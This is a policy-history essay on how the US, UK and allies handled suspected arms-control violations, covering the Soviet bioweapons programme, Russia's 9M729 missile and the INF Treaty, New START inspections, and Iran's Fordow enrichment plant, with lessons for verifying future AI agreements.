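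Yeltsin put people who had run the weapons programmes in charge of carrying out the ban. He promised to dismiss Yuri Kalinin, the general in charge of Biopreparat, but left him in place. Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, told Urban that his ministry did not really know what Biopreparat was doing: "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?" Yeltsin complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies. Unlike Gorbachev, he had publicly committed himself to ending the programme, but he still could not get a reliable account of it.

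London and Washington continued to protest in private. On 24 August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and his American counterpart, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote to Kozyrev that parts of the programme were continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". They said scientists were working towards industrial production of a plague strain that could resist 16 antibiotics. Urban obtained the letter and published extracts the following January. Hansard's *HC Deb 27 January 1993 vol 217 c701W* (1993) records that four days later another Foreign Office minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that the exchanges with Moscow were confidential and that the government had no plans to publish them.

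In September 1992, after another scientist from Pasechnik's old institute had defected, the American, British and Russian governments met in Moscow and signed the Trilateral Statement. Russia acknowledged that the violation had continued until March of that year and agreed to allow visits, eventually including visits to military sites. Russian officials could visit American and British laboratories in return.

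British and American officials visited four facilities under the agreement, in two rounds in October 1993 and January 1994. Hansard's *HC Deb 29 April 1999 vol 330 c258W* (1999) lists no later visits. Russian negotiators refused to open the defence ministry's laboratories until the three sides had agreed on definitions and rules of conduct. They argued that the lack of such rules had led earlier visitors to make false accusations. They also cited reciprocity to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. The talks lapsed in 1996, when Yeltsin let Bill Clinton know he did not want to hear about the subject again.

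The military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. In April 2002 the United States declined to certify that Russia was complying with the convention, and this held up American aid for securing Russia's weapons (Rissanen 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*).

### Why London and Washington stayed quiet

Western governments had a lot to lose in the spring of 1990. American documents published by the National Security Archive (2020) describe Gorbachev's position before the Washington summit. Matlock found him "less a man in control" than an embattled leader. Lithuania had declared independence, the economy was failing, and Gorbachev was asking the West for loans. After a five-hour meeting in May, Baker warned Bush that Gorbachev would react strongly to anything that added to his troubles.

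They also needed Gorbachev's agreement on Germany and arms control. The United States wanted a united Germany in NATO, but Soviet troops were still stationed in East Germany. Washington and Moscow had also not finished negotiating START. Thatcher told Gorbachev at their June meeting that he would have her full support, "both privately and publicly". That promise would have been hard to keep while publicly accusing his government of developing plague as a weapon.

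Protecting the source was another reason for protesting in private, though a weaker one than usual because Moscow already knew who had defected and roughly what he could reveal. Publicity would still have shown Soviet officials how much he had said and which facilities the West had not heard about. It might also have endangered any other informants.

Britain seems to have pressed the Soviets harder than the United States did. The Maryland lecture calls Britain "very tough" and notes that it opposed reciprocal visits, which later gave Russia a means of obstruction. It is unclear whether Britain also wanted to go public and the United States resisted. Downing Street's file on biological weapons policy from 1989 to 1991 might settle the question, but the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence (Biological and chemical weapons)* lists it as still withheld.

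### What publicity might have changed

Critics argue that protesting in private gave the programme time. By 1990 its scientists had tested a new generation of genetically modified agents and had them ready, although the factories never stockpiled any. Research continued throughout the private exchanges, and Hurd and Eagleburger's letter shows that both governments believed it was still going on more than two years after the démarche. During that time Gorbachev faced no visible consequences for his denials. In Iklé's terms, Britain and the United States had detected the breach and then shown the cheater that they valued other things more.

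A public charge could have put more pressure on Gorbachev. Congress might have refused to approve START or economic help until inspectors had seen the laboratories, much as it had insisted on the dismantling of the radar. Gorbachev would also have faced questions at home, where newspapers had begun to investigate official secrets. In August 1990 *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, a Soviet weekly, called for an inquiry into the Sverdlovsk deaths. In a CIA translation, the article opens with an American scandal that Soviet readers would probably have compared with Sverdlovsk, the deaths of 6,400 sheep near an army test site in Utah in 1968. The US Army had denied responsibility for eight months before the evidence forced it to admit a mistake.

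The United States had already accused the Soviet Union publicly in 1984, and the programme grew anyway. A new accusation would have had a far better witness, but the public would still have had to trust one defector's word about buildings that outsiders could not enter. Soviet officials had a civilian explanation ready for each building.

Publicity might also have strengthened Gorbachev's opponents. Yazov and Kryuchkov, who both defended the programme's secrecy, helped to lead the attempted coup against him in August 1991, so Western fears for his survival were reasonable. A humiliating scandal a year earlier could have forced him to confront them or given them a reason to move against him sooner.

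Events after 1992 also suggest that publicity has limited effect. Russia had publicly admitted the violation by then, but its generals still kept foreigners out of the military laboratories. The prospect of inspection seems to have had more effect on the programme than exposure did. In 1986, negotiations on a chemical weapons ban led the Politburo to expect foreign visitors, so it ordered the destruction of germ weapon stockpiles and filling lines. The defence ministry and Biopreparat won repeated delays, but much of that equipment was gone by 1991. The order did not cover research, which was easier to hide.

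A public charge would also have reached the convention's other members, which numbered more than 110 in 1990. Under Carnegie and Carson's pessimism mechanism, some might have taken the treaty less seriously if they learned that one of its three depositaries had cheated from the start. Some governments worried about this in 2001, when the United States publicly accused several countries of violating the convention and said it would contact others privately. Rissanen reports that states that had not been accused also resisted an American proposal to call on violators to comply. They feared that acknowledging secret programmes without acting against them would undermine the treaty.

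Nobody can tell which of these effects would have been strongest. The Soviet Union collapsed 19 months after the démarche, so private pressure had little time to persuade its government. Yeltsin's admission followed private pressure, a change of leaders and the end of the Communist state, and their effects cannot be separated.

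## Russia's 9M729 missile and the end of the INF Treaty

The United States complained to Russia in private for 14 months before publicly accusing it, in July 2014, of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. It continued to meet Russian officials until January 2019 while gradually publishing more detail. Russia never admitted a breach and deployed the missile, which it called the 9M729. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. In earlier disputes, Washington had protested mainly in private about Soviet germ weapons after 1989 and had repeatedly accused Moscow in public over the Krasnoyarsk radar. With the 9M729, it moved from private protest to public accusation while the missile was still under development.

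### How legal tests could hide a banned missile

The 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that either side could test those missiles on land if it used a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and looked different from an operational one.

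The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* describes how Russia exploited this exception. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range missile. Together, these tests gave Russia a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher. Coats thought Russia had expected its permitted cruise missiles, which it tested at the same site, to hide the violation.

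Flights from the fixed launcher or the vehicle alone would not have proved a breach. American intelligence had to show that both launchers had fired the same type of missile. If they had, the treaty banned every missile of that type and every launcher of the type that had fired it.

The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance flown in tests, but a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before its fuel ran out. Russia therefore could not make the 9M729 legal simply by keeping its flights short. Because a cruise missile can turn in flight or come down with fuel left, analysts had to estimate its maximum range from its weight and fuel as well as from the flights they observed.

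### From the first tests to withdrawal

Eleven years passed between the first tests and the end of the treaty.

| Event | Date | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Russia begins flight tests | 2008 | – |
| Obama administration briefs Congress | Late 2011 | About 3 years |
| American officials raise the tests with Moscow | May 2013 | About 18 months |
| *New York Times* reports the suspicion | 29 January 2014 | 8 months |
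| Obama writes to Putin and the State Department publishes its finding | 28–29 July 2014 | 6 months |
| The treaty's commission meets | 15–16 November 2016 | 2 years and 3½ months |
| Russia deploys the missile | December 2016 | 1 month |
| An American official publicly names the missile | 29 November 2017 | Nearly 12 months |
| Coats explains the tests | 30 November 2018 | 12 months |
| American withdrawal takes effect | 2 August 2019 | 8 months |

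Some of the early delay had a technical cause. Rose Gottemoeller, the undersecretary of state who led the talks with Russia, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile. It learned only later in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the two-step testing may also help explain why the Obama administration released no "smoking gun".

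Republican senators suspected a political motive. The Senate had approved New START in December 2010, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Raises INF Concerns With Russia* describes a letter in which Kelly Ayotte and Roger Wicker questioned whether the administration had withheld information about the suspected violation until after that vote. Republicans also held up Gottemoeller's confirmation. No public evidence settles the matter, but the technical explanation fits the first three years better than the next 18 months. The administration was worried enough to brief Congress by late 2011 but did not ask Russia about the tests until May 2013.

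The suspicion then leaked to the *New York Times*. The State Department confirmed the story the next day but said agencies were still reviewing whether Russia had broken the treaty. The most recent public compliance report, covering 2012, had not mentioned the INF Treaty.

The United States made its formal charge at a bad time. The compliance report had been due in April, according to Kuhnhenn (2014) in *U.S. accuses Russia of violating arms control treaty by testing cruise missile*, but it appeared in late July. That was less than two weeks after a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine, and the same week that the United States and the European Union planned new sanctions on Russia. Moscow could easily present the accusation as part of a wider campaign. Its foreign ministry called the charge baseless and objected to "loudspeaker diplomacy", according to TASS's *US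 statements that Russia breaks INF Treaty unfounded*.

### The dispute over evidence

The 2014 finding did not name the missile or cite any evidence, so outside experts spent the next three years guessing which missile it meant. Some suspected the R-500, a shorter-range cruise missile, while others suspected the RS-26 ballistic missile or a naval missile that Russia had fired from the wrong launcher. The United States eventually ruled out the R-500 and the RS-26. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists complained in RFE/RL's *Impasse Over U.S.-Russia Nuclear Treaty Hardens As Washington Threatens 'Countermeasures'* that a government making such a strong allegation "should have something to show for it".

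American officials insisted that Russia already knew which missile they meant. Gottemoeller told RFE/RL in 2015 that Moscow's requests for more information were a "fishing expedition" to discover what the United States knew and how it had found out. Two years later, according to Arms Control Today's *INF Dispute Adds to U.S.-Russia Tensions* (2017), the State Department said it had given Russia details including the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that built the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. The Russian foreign ministry dismissed these as "odd bits and pieces".

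According to TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia's alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in November 2018 that Russia needed three things: the name of the missile, the particular launches alleged to have broken the treaty, and objective data showing that the missile had flown farther than the treaty allowed. He said the United States had still not supplied such data.

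Both governments had a point, because identifying the missile and proving its range required different information. The makers' names and the test coordinates should have been enough for Russia to identify the missile, so its claim to have received nothing useful is hard to believe. But those details do not prove how far the missile flew. To prove that, the United States would have had to share tracking data or other intelligence that could expose its sources and methods. It would not take that risk, so Russia could keep demanding evidence it was unlikely to get.

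The INF Treaty's own forum, the Special Verification Commission, did not resolve the dispute. Either side could convene it and the other then had to attend, but it had not met since the early 2000s. Gottemoeller argued in 2015 that a session would be pointless while Russia denied that the missile existed. Thomas Moore, a former Senate staff member, replied that even a fruitless session would be useful, because the United States could then announce that Russia had refused to answer and that countermeasures would follow.

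In October 2016, Washington called a meeting after signs that Russia was building more missiles than it needed for testing. American, Russian, Belarusian, Kazakh and Ukrainian delegations met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November and made no progress. Donald Trump had won the presidential election a week earlier, so Moscow had little reason to compromise before seeing what he would do. Russia deployed the missile the next month.

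In *A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal*, Esin (2019), a former chief of staff of Russia's strategic missile forces, blames the commission's format, which did not provide for regular exchanges between technical experts. The complaint is fair, because the SALT commission had dealt with suspicions routinely, whereas the INF commission met on this dispute only after two years of public accusation, when the missile was almost ready for service.

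### How Moscow's account changed

CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that Christopher Ford, then a National Security Council official, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 on 29 November 2017. Within weeks Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, acknowledged for the first time that it existed, but denied that Russia had built or tested anything illegal, according to DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*.

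Coats saw this as a switch from one cover story to another. Esin's innocent explanation is that Russia learned only in late 2017 which missile the Americans meant, and then told them when and how far it had flown. The makers' names and test coordinates make that hard to accept.

Russia's new account was much more specific. Ryabkov described the 9M729 as an upgrade of a missile for the short-range Iskander system and said its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres. On 23 January 2019 the defence ministry showed the launcher and the missile's container to journalists and foreign military attachés. Officers said the missile was 53 centimetres longer than its predecessor, the 9M728, because it had a bigger warhead and a new guidance system. They said the engine and fuel supply were the same and the maximum range was 480 kilometres, 10 less than the 9M728's.

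The United States and its main allies stayed away from Moscow's display of the missile. American officials argued, correctly, that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its container. But the Russians had also claimed that every surface-to-surface missile they fired from the test site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental ones, had stayed under the treaty limit. This seemed to contradict the American account of long flights from a fixed launcher. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, noticed that the Russian list of tests left out naval missiles. He urged the United States to state exactly where the Russian claim was wrong, though he doubted that it would.

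The war in Ukraine produced better evidence about the missile's range. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a senior Ukrainian official who said Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, after two launches in 2022. Reuters' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* quotes Ukrainian prosecutors as saying that one of the missiles, fired on 5 October, flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Independent analysts who examined photographs of debris, some of it stamped "9M729", thought the missile was very probably genuine. The flight makes the claimed 480-kilometre limit much less plausible, though it does not prove what the missile could do in 2014, because Russia could have modified it after the treaty ended.

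### Russia's counter-charges

Russia in turn accused the United States of violating the treaty in three ways. The least persuasive accusation concerned the target missiles that the United States fired to test its missile defences. One, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres and used engines from retired long-range missiles. But the treaty allowed the use of old rocket stages for research, and the targets had never carried warheads.

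Russia's complaint about armed drones had a basis in the treaty's wording. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and drones such as the Predator and Reaper arguably fit that description. The United States replied that a drone carries weapons and returns to base, whereas a cruise missile destroys itself, which is a sensible distinction but not one included in the treaty's definition.

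Russia's most serious charge concerned the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile defence base in Romania. On ships, the Mk-41 can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range far above 500 kilometres. American officials said the land version had a different purpose and lacked the software and fire-control equipment to launch Tomahawks. They also argued that the treaty covered only launchers for ground-launched missiles, and that the Tomahawk was a naval weapon. The Congressional Research Service found the treaty's definitions somewhat circular. It judged the American reading correct but thought the United States might need to do more to show Russia how the land launchers differed from those on ships.

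In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a cruise missile from a land-based Mk-41 launcher in California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the system tested was not the one in Romania. The test showed why Russia had worried about the launcher, though it did not show that the United States had broken the treaty.

These charges might have been the basis for a bargain. In *After Deployment*, Wolfsthal (2017) proposed letting Russians visit the missile defence bases if Russia let Americans verify that it had eliminated the 9M729. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to show the missile to American experts in return for openness about the Romanian launchers. The United States rejected the offer and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment. A display could not have settled the dispute over the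 missile's range, but the refusal helped Moscow argue that Washington no longer wanted a solution.

### What the private talks achieved

When the White House announced the withdrawal, it said that nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed to persuade Russia to comply. Gottemoeller had claimed a smaller success in December 2015, when she told Congress that Russia had not yet deployed the missile because doing so would confirm to the world that it was cheating. Russia deployed it a year later. According to Coats, the flight tests had continued until 2015, so Russia may simply have deployed the missile when it was ready.

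The United States had little to threaten Russia with. Wolfsthal doubted that a limited number of the missiles mattered much militarily, and reported that European allies thought they lacked a legal basis for sanctions over a treaty they had not joined. In December 2017, after Russia had deployed the 9M729, the Trump administration announced economic measures against companies involved with the missile and began research on a ground-launched missile of its own.

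Threatening to leave the INF Treaty also put less pressure on Russia than threatening to leave the ABM Treaty had put on the Soviet Union in 1988, when Gorbachev wanted to keep it. Russian officials had complained since at least 2007 that the INF Treaty barred Russia from having missiles that several of its neighbours could build, and had suggested that Russia and the United States both leave it. Coats believed Russia preferred to keep the United States bound by the treaty while secretly building the missile. If so, Russia would have liked the treaty to survive but could accept losing it.

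Briefings for allies achieved more than the talks with Moscow, though slowly. The United States told a NATO committee about its concerns in January 2014. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general said only that a Russian violation was the "most plausible assessment". Two months later, NATO foreign ministers endorsed the American finding outright in their *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). When the treaty ended, the allies held Russia solely responsible, although Germany, France and the European Union had criticised Trump's decision to withdraw.

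### Whether earlier publicity would have helped

A public charge before 2011 would have been risky because American analysts did not yet know that the missile was ground-launched, and Russia could have answered that it was testing a legal naval weapon. Between late 2011 and July 2014, the American case was stronger and the missile was still in testing. In principle, Russia could have backed down more easily then than later, because it had spent less on the missile and had not equipped any units with it.

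The United States accused Russia in July 2014, well before the missile was deployed, and Russia deployed it anyway. Making the same vague accusation two years sooner would probably have changed little. A more detailed accusation is more likely to have made a difference. Russia stopped denying the missile's existence only after Ford named it in public. If the United States had named it in 2014, Russia would have had to defend a specific weapon more than two years before deploying it, and European governments might have accepted the finding sooner.

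Wolfsthal, who had worked on the issue in the Obama administration, told Congress in March 2017 that he respected the intelligence agencies' concerns but had come to favour releasing more of the evidence, which he considered compelling. He thought publicity would hurt Russia because its leaders valued their standing in nuclear diplomacy.

Some of the secrecy was also hard to justify. The United States had already given Russia the names of the manufacturers and the coordinates of the tests, so publishing them would have told Moscow little new. The missile's name may have been more sensitive. Esin says American officials refused to give it for fear of exposing a source, and only the intelligence agencies know whether naming the missile in 2017 exposed one.

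Even full disclosure might not have saved the treaty. Once Russia acknowledged the missile, the dispute shifted to the missile's range, which outsiders could not measure. Russia also needed Western agreement on other matters less in 2014 than the Soviet Union had in 1989, and it had just shown in Crimea that it would accept a great deal of condemnation.

### The Helsinki summit and the decision to withdraw

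Trump met Vladimir Putin in Helsinki on 16 July 2018, three months before he announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (October 2018 edition) notes that the leaders did not address the dispute at their press conference but may have discussed it privately. At the press conference, Putin listed the treaty's implementation among several arms control subjects but did not mention the missile. The two men talked for about two hours with only interpreters present, and neither government has published a record. The meeting therefore can't show that leader-level pressure failed, since the public doesn't know whether Trump applied any.

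Little is known about Obama's direct dealings with Putin on the subject either. In his July 2014 letter, Obama proposed high-level talks on saving the treaty, but Gottemoeller later declined to say whether the two presidents had discussed it themselves.

The public finding did not lead directly to withdrawal. It gave Congress an official violation to cite, and over the next four years legislators demanded reports, funded work on a new missile and declared Russia in material breach. Yet in December 2017 the Trump administration still said it wanted to preserve the treaty. When Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, he cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. Esin considers the violation a pretext and stresses the role of John Bolton, a long-standing critic of the treaty who became national security adviser that year. He adds that the American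 embassy had given Moscow a detailed list of questions about the missile only days before the announcement. The administration would probably have waited for the answers if it had still wanted to save the treaty.

### New START inspections and Russia's suspension

A later public finding against Russia, in January 2023, concerned conduct that nobody disputed. The United States and Russia had stopped inspecting each other's nuclear bases under New START in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 8 August 2022, when the United States wanted to resume inspections, Russia announced that it was temporarily closing its bases to inspectors. It complained that Western sanctions and travel restrictions prevented its inspectors from reaching American sites, but the United States denied this. The two sides planned to discuss the problem in the treaty's consultative commission in Cairo from 29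 November, but Russia called off the session the day before.

On 31 January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and failing to meet in the commission. Officials said Russia could correct both problems by admitting inspectors and attending a session. On 21 February, Putin suspended Russia's participation.

The war in Ukraine is a more likely reason why Putin suspended the treaty than the finding is, though the finding may have affected when he did so. Public pressure featured in his speech, in which he ridiculed a NATO statement of 3 February urging Russia to allow inspections. But he also accused the West of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack the bases where Russia kept its long-range bombers. Russia had refused inspections almost six months before the finding and cancelled the commission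 two months before it, so the finding cannot have caused either decision.

The State Department also had little freedom to delay, because the Senate, when it approved New START, had required a report by the end of each January on how the treaty was working. The finding exposed no intelligence source, because Russia had announced the refusal itself. After the suspension, Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers, but inspections had not resumed when New START expired in February 2026.

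## Iran's Fordow plant and the use of inspectors as intermediaries

A government that suspects an NPT member of hiding nuclear work can secretly give its evidence to the nuclear inspectorate, the IAEA, an option that the treaties in the earlier disputes did not offer. The agency's staff can then ask to see the site, and its board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA learned of undeclared facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies.

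### Satellite pictures of North Korea

North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992 that it had separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times. The nuclear waste they tested did not match the declared plutonium either. In a briefing to the Security Council, which the IAEA (1993) later published, its director general, Hans Blix, compared the waste and the plutonium to gloves from different pairs.

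Separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. American satellite pictures suggested where the missing waste might be. Two agency officials had visited one building in September 1992, and their hosts had said it had a single storey. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping now concealed. Other pictures showed North Korea covering what looked like a waste site with earth and planting trees on it.

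Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he hoped North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, a step the agency had never taken at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that both sites were military. Later that month, agency staff showed the pictures to the board in closed session. A former inspector recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the board had never before seen a presentation of the evidence against one country.

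The board agreed without a vote to call for access, but North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board found the country in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The crisis continued until 1994, when former president Jimmy Carter's visit to North Korea led to a negotiated settlement, the Agreed Framework.

The pictures were persuasive partly because they were consistent with samples the inspectors had collected themselves. Without those samples, the board would have had to rely largely on US claims about a hidden basement. But even after it was convinced, the board could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

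### Why Western governments waited

Iran built its secret Fordow plant, near the city of Qom, to enrich uranium, which can fuel power stations at low enrichment and bombs at high enrichment. Iran's other enrichment plant, at Natanz, had been under inspection since it was exposed in 2002, so inspectors would notice if Iran made weapons-grade uranium there. American, British and French intelligence services therefore looked for a second, hidden plant, and by 2009 they had been watching Fordow for several years.

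In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), American officials said they had known from the start that Iran intended the site for enrichment, but had stayed silent because an underground facility at an early stage of construction "could have multiple uses". They wanted to wait until construction was far enough along to match the intelligence. The design had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. That was too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for one or two bombs a year.

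The wait also gave them time to strengthen their case. One official said they had learned that such accusations had to be presented very credibly. He did not mention Iraq, but in 2003 the agency had rejected intelligence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that intelligence proved false.

A reporter asked whether it would have been better to expose the site before Iran had nearly finished it. The officials thought that would have been a "terrible mistake". American analysts faced a similar problem with the 9M729 missile, whose early tests Russia could have passed off as legal. In both cases, waiting made the accusation stronger but gave the other side time to build.

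Barack Obama learned of the plant before he took office. His officials later found out that Iran had learned the plant was no longer secret, though they refused to say when or how. They thought Iran might now disclose the plant itself, so in the summer of 2009 they began preparing a joint intelligence briefing for the IAEA with Britain and France. The briefing covered the plant, the workshops supplying it and how Iran had decided to build it. The U.S. government also drafted a background paper, talking points and answers to likely questions, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *U.S. statements regarding the disclosure of the Qom enrichment plant* (2009) reproduces.

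### From Iran's letter to the Pittsburgh announcement

Iran wrote to the agency first. According to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, Iran said in its letter of 21 September that a new "pilot" plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5 per cent, and promised further details "in an appropriate and due time". The agency told the Americans about the letter, and they brought their plans forward.

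| September 2009 | Who heard | From whom | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | IAEA | Iran | A short letter |
| 23 | Russian president Dmitry Medvedev | Obama | An outline, in conversation |
| 24 | IAEA | American, British and French intelligence services | A detailed technical briefing |
| 24–25 | Congressional leaders | Obama administration | A briefing |
| 25 | Russia, China and Germany | United States and its partners | Much of the technical intelligence |
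| 25 | Everyone | Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown | A public charge |

Obama, Sarkozy and Brown spoke at a summit in Pittsburgh. Obama said the plant's size and configuration were "inconsistent with a peaceful program", and Sarkozy called for sanctions if Iran had not changed course by December. Their statements appear in the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009).

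The agency therefore had the Western evidence in confidence for only a day. Its inspectors were useful mainly because they could test a public charge and see parts of the plant that satellites could not. The case provides little evidence of what they could have achieved if the three governments had stayed quiet. American officials declined to say whether they would otherwise have kept the secret during the talks with Iran planned for 1 October.

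Exposure also hurt Iran more directly than it had hurt Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar or the 9M729 missile. Much of Fordow's military value depended on its not being inspected. In Iklé's terms, exposure imposed part of the penalty for being caught without governments having to agree on a response. For that reason, American officials called the exposure a "victory". But Iran still had a heavily protected underground plant, which it could use for weapons if it ever expelled the inspectors.

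### What the inspectors found

Iran agreed on 4 October to admit IAEA inspectors and supplied preliminary design information two weeks later. Inspectors entered the plant on 26 and 27 October, according to the IAEA's (2009) November report. They found construction well advanced and the piping for the centrifuges in place, but no centrifuges. They also confirmed that the plant was designed for about 3,000 machines, as the Western services had said. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* notes that Fordow was now subject to regular inspection.

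Inspectors had gained access to Fordow after a month, whereas North Korea had refused access altogether. But Iran had acknowledged in its own letter that the plant was a nuclear facility, so unlike North Korea, it could hardly claim that the site was purely military. Iran's fear of exposure may have contributed as much to the inspectors' access as the announcement in Pittsburgh.

The inspectors could confirm what the plant was but not why Iran had built it. Iran told them it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. The Washington Note's *IAEA Report on Qom Facility Out* records that on 6 November the agency asked Iran whether it had decided to build any.

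### When Iran had to declare the plant

WGCU (2009) reported that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad maintained Iran had broken no rule because the plant would not operate for another 18 months. His argument depended on Code 3.1, part of the arrangements that put Iran's safeguards agreement into practice. The original version required a state to report a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. If that version applied, Iran had reported the plant about a year before it had to.

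The agency had since replaced the rule with one requiring a state to report as soon as it decides to build. Iran had accepted the change but announced in March 2007 that it no longer considered itself bound by it. The agency replied that a state could not withdraw from the modified code unilaterally, because changing the arrangements required the agency's agreement.

American officials added that construction had begun before March 2007, so Iran had been obliged to declare the plant even under its own reading of the law. The Washington Institute later cited compelling evidence that Iran was already designing and preparing Fordow in 2005. The Security Council had also demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment work, which covered the plant regardless of when Iran declared it.

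In a resolution of 27 November 2009, the IAEA board said that building the plant was "in breach of" Iran's obligation to suspend enrichment, but called the late notice "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations under the technical arrangements (IAEA, 2009). The board also urged Iran to stop construction at once and explain the plant's purpose and history (United Nations, 2009).

### How Russia and China reacted

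*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that the plant surprised Moscow. Medvedev expressed concern on the day of the announcement and urged Iran to cooperate with the inspectors. Earlier that week, he had said that sanctions might become necessary if diplomacy failed. American officials presented this as an early success for their strategy, but it is unclear how much the news about Fordow influenced him, since he had been discussing Iran with Obama for months.

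China was more reserved. Obama had met President Hu Jintao earlier that week without mentioning the plant, and a Chinese spokesman spoke against sanctions the day before the announcement. The Americans explained that Beijing had not yet absorbed the new intelligence.

Both countries nevertheless voted for the November resolution, which passed by 25 votes to 3. DW's *Iran rebuked* (2009) reports that Venezuela, Malaysia and Cuba opposed it. An American cable released by WikiLeaks (2009) reports that Western diplomats lobbied for votes in Vienna and in national capitals, and that the drafters added Chinese wording about a diplomatic solution. Russia spoke in support, but China said nothing. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had privately advised against any resolution.

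Fordow only partly explains the vote, which also reflected irritation that Iran was backing away from a proposed deal on fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Still, the inspectors had by then confirmed the main facts, so no government had to rely only on Western intelligence. Iran dismissed the resolution as intimidation. American officials said work at the site had continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IAEA board votes to censure Iran*.

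Inspectors could still follow events at Fordow ten years later. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) updated the agency's board on the plant as Iran prepared to resume enrichment there, which the 2015 nuclear deal had halted. In June 2025 the United States bombed the site. American officials cited "new intelligence" to support Donald Trump's claims of success (The Guardian, *Trump officials cite 'new intelligence' to back president's claims of success*, 2025). Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July, so outsiders again had to judge the plant largely from intelligence.

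### The disclosure dilemma

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) offers a general explanation for why governments give secrets to inspectors. The evidence most likely to convince others may also reveal sources and methods. In the 1990s, for example, Germany released aerial photographs showing evidence of mass graves in Bosnia, and Bosnian Serb forces then returned to the graves and scattered the remains.

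Removing the sensitive details before publication is often a poor solution, because the charge may not be believable without them. Telling only close allies may not help either. In a draft chapter of their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson point out that the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

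A government that cannot prove a breach publicly without exposing its source can turn to an international agency, if the agency can keep secrets and other governments consider it impartial. The agency receives the evidence in confidence, checks it against other information and publishes only its conclusions. Some draft AI agreements propose a similar office. The arrangement can work even if there is some risk of a leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values proving a breach in public at 50 and keeping its source at 80. It will not publish the evidence. If telling the agency is worth 30 and carries a 10 per cent risk of exposing the source, the expected loss is 8, so the government shares what it knows. It would stay silent only if the risk rose above 37.5 per cent.

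By late September 2009, the dilemma over whether to disclose Fordow had mostly disappeared. Iran knew that the plant had been discovered, so Western intelligence services had less to lose by speaking publicly about it.

To test the theory, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and examined every known case of nuclear proliferation. They compared the periods before and after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, a reform that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. After the reform, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Inspectors therefore have a role in cases where Carnegie and Carson's earlier work warned that public exposure could weaken a treaty.

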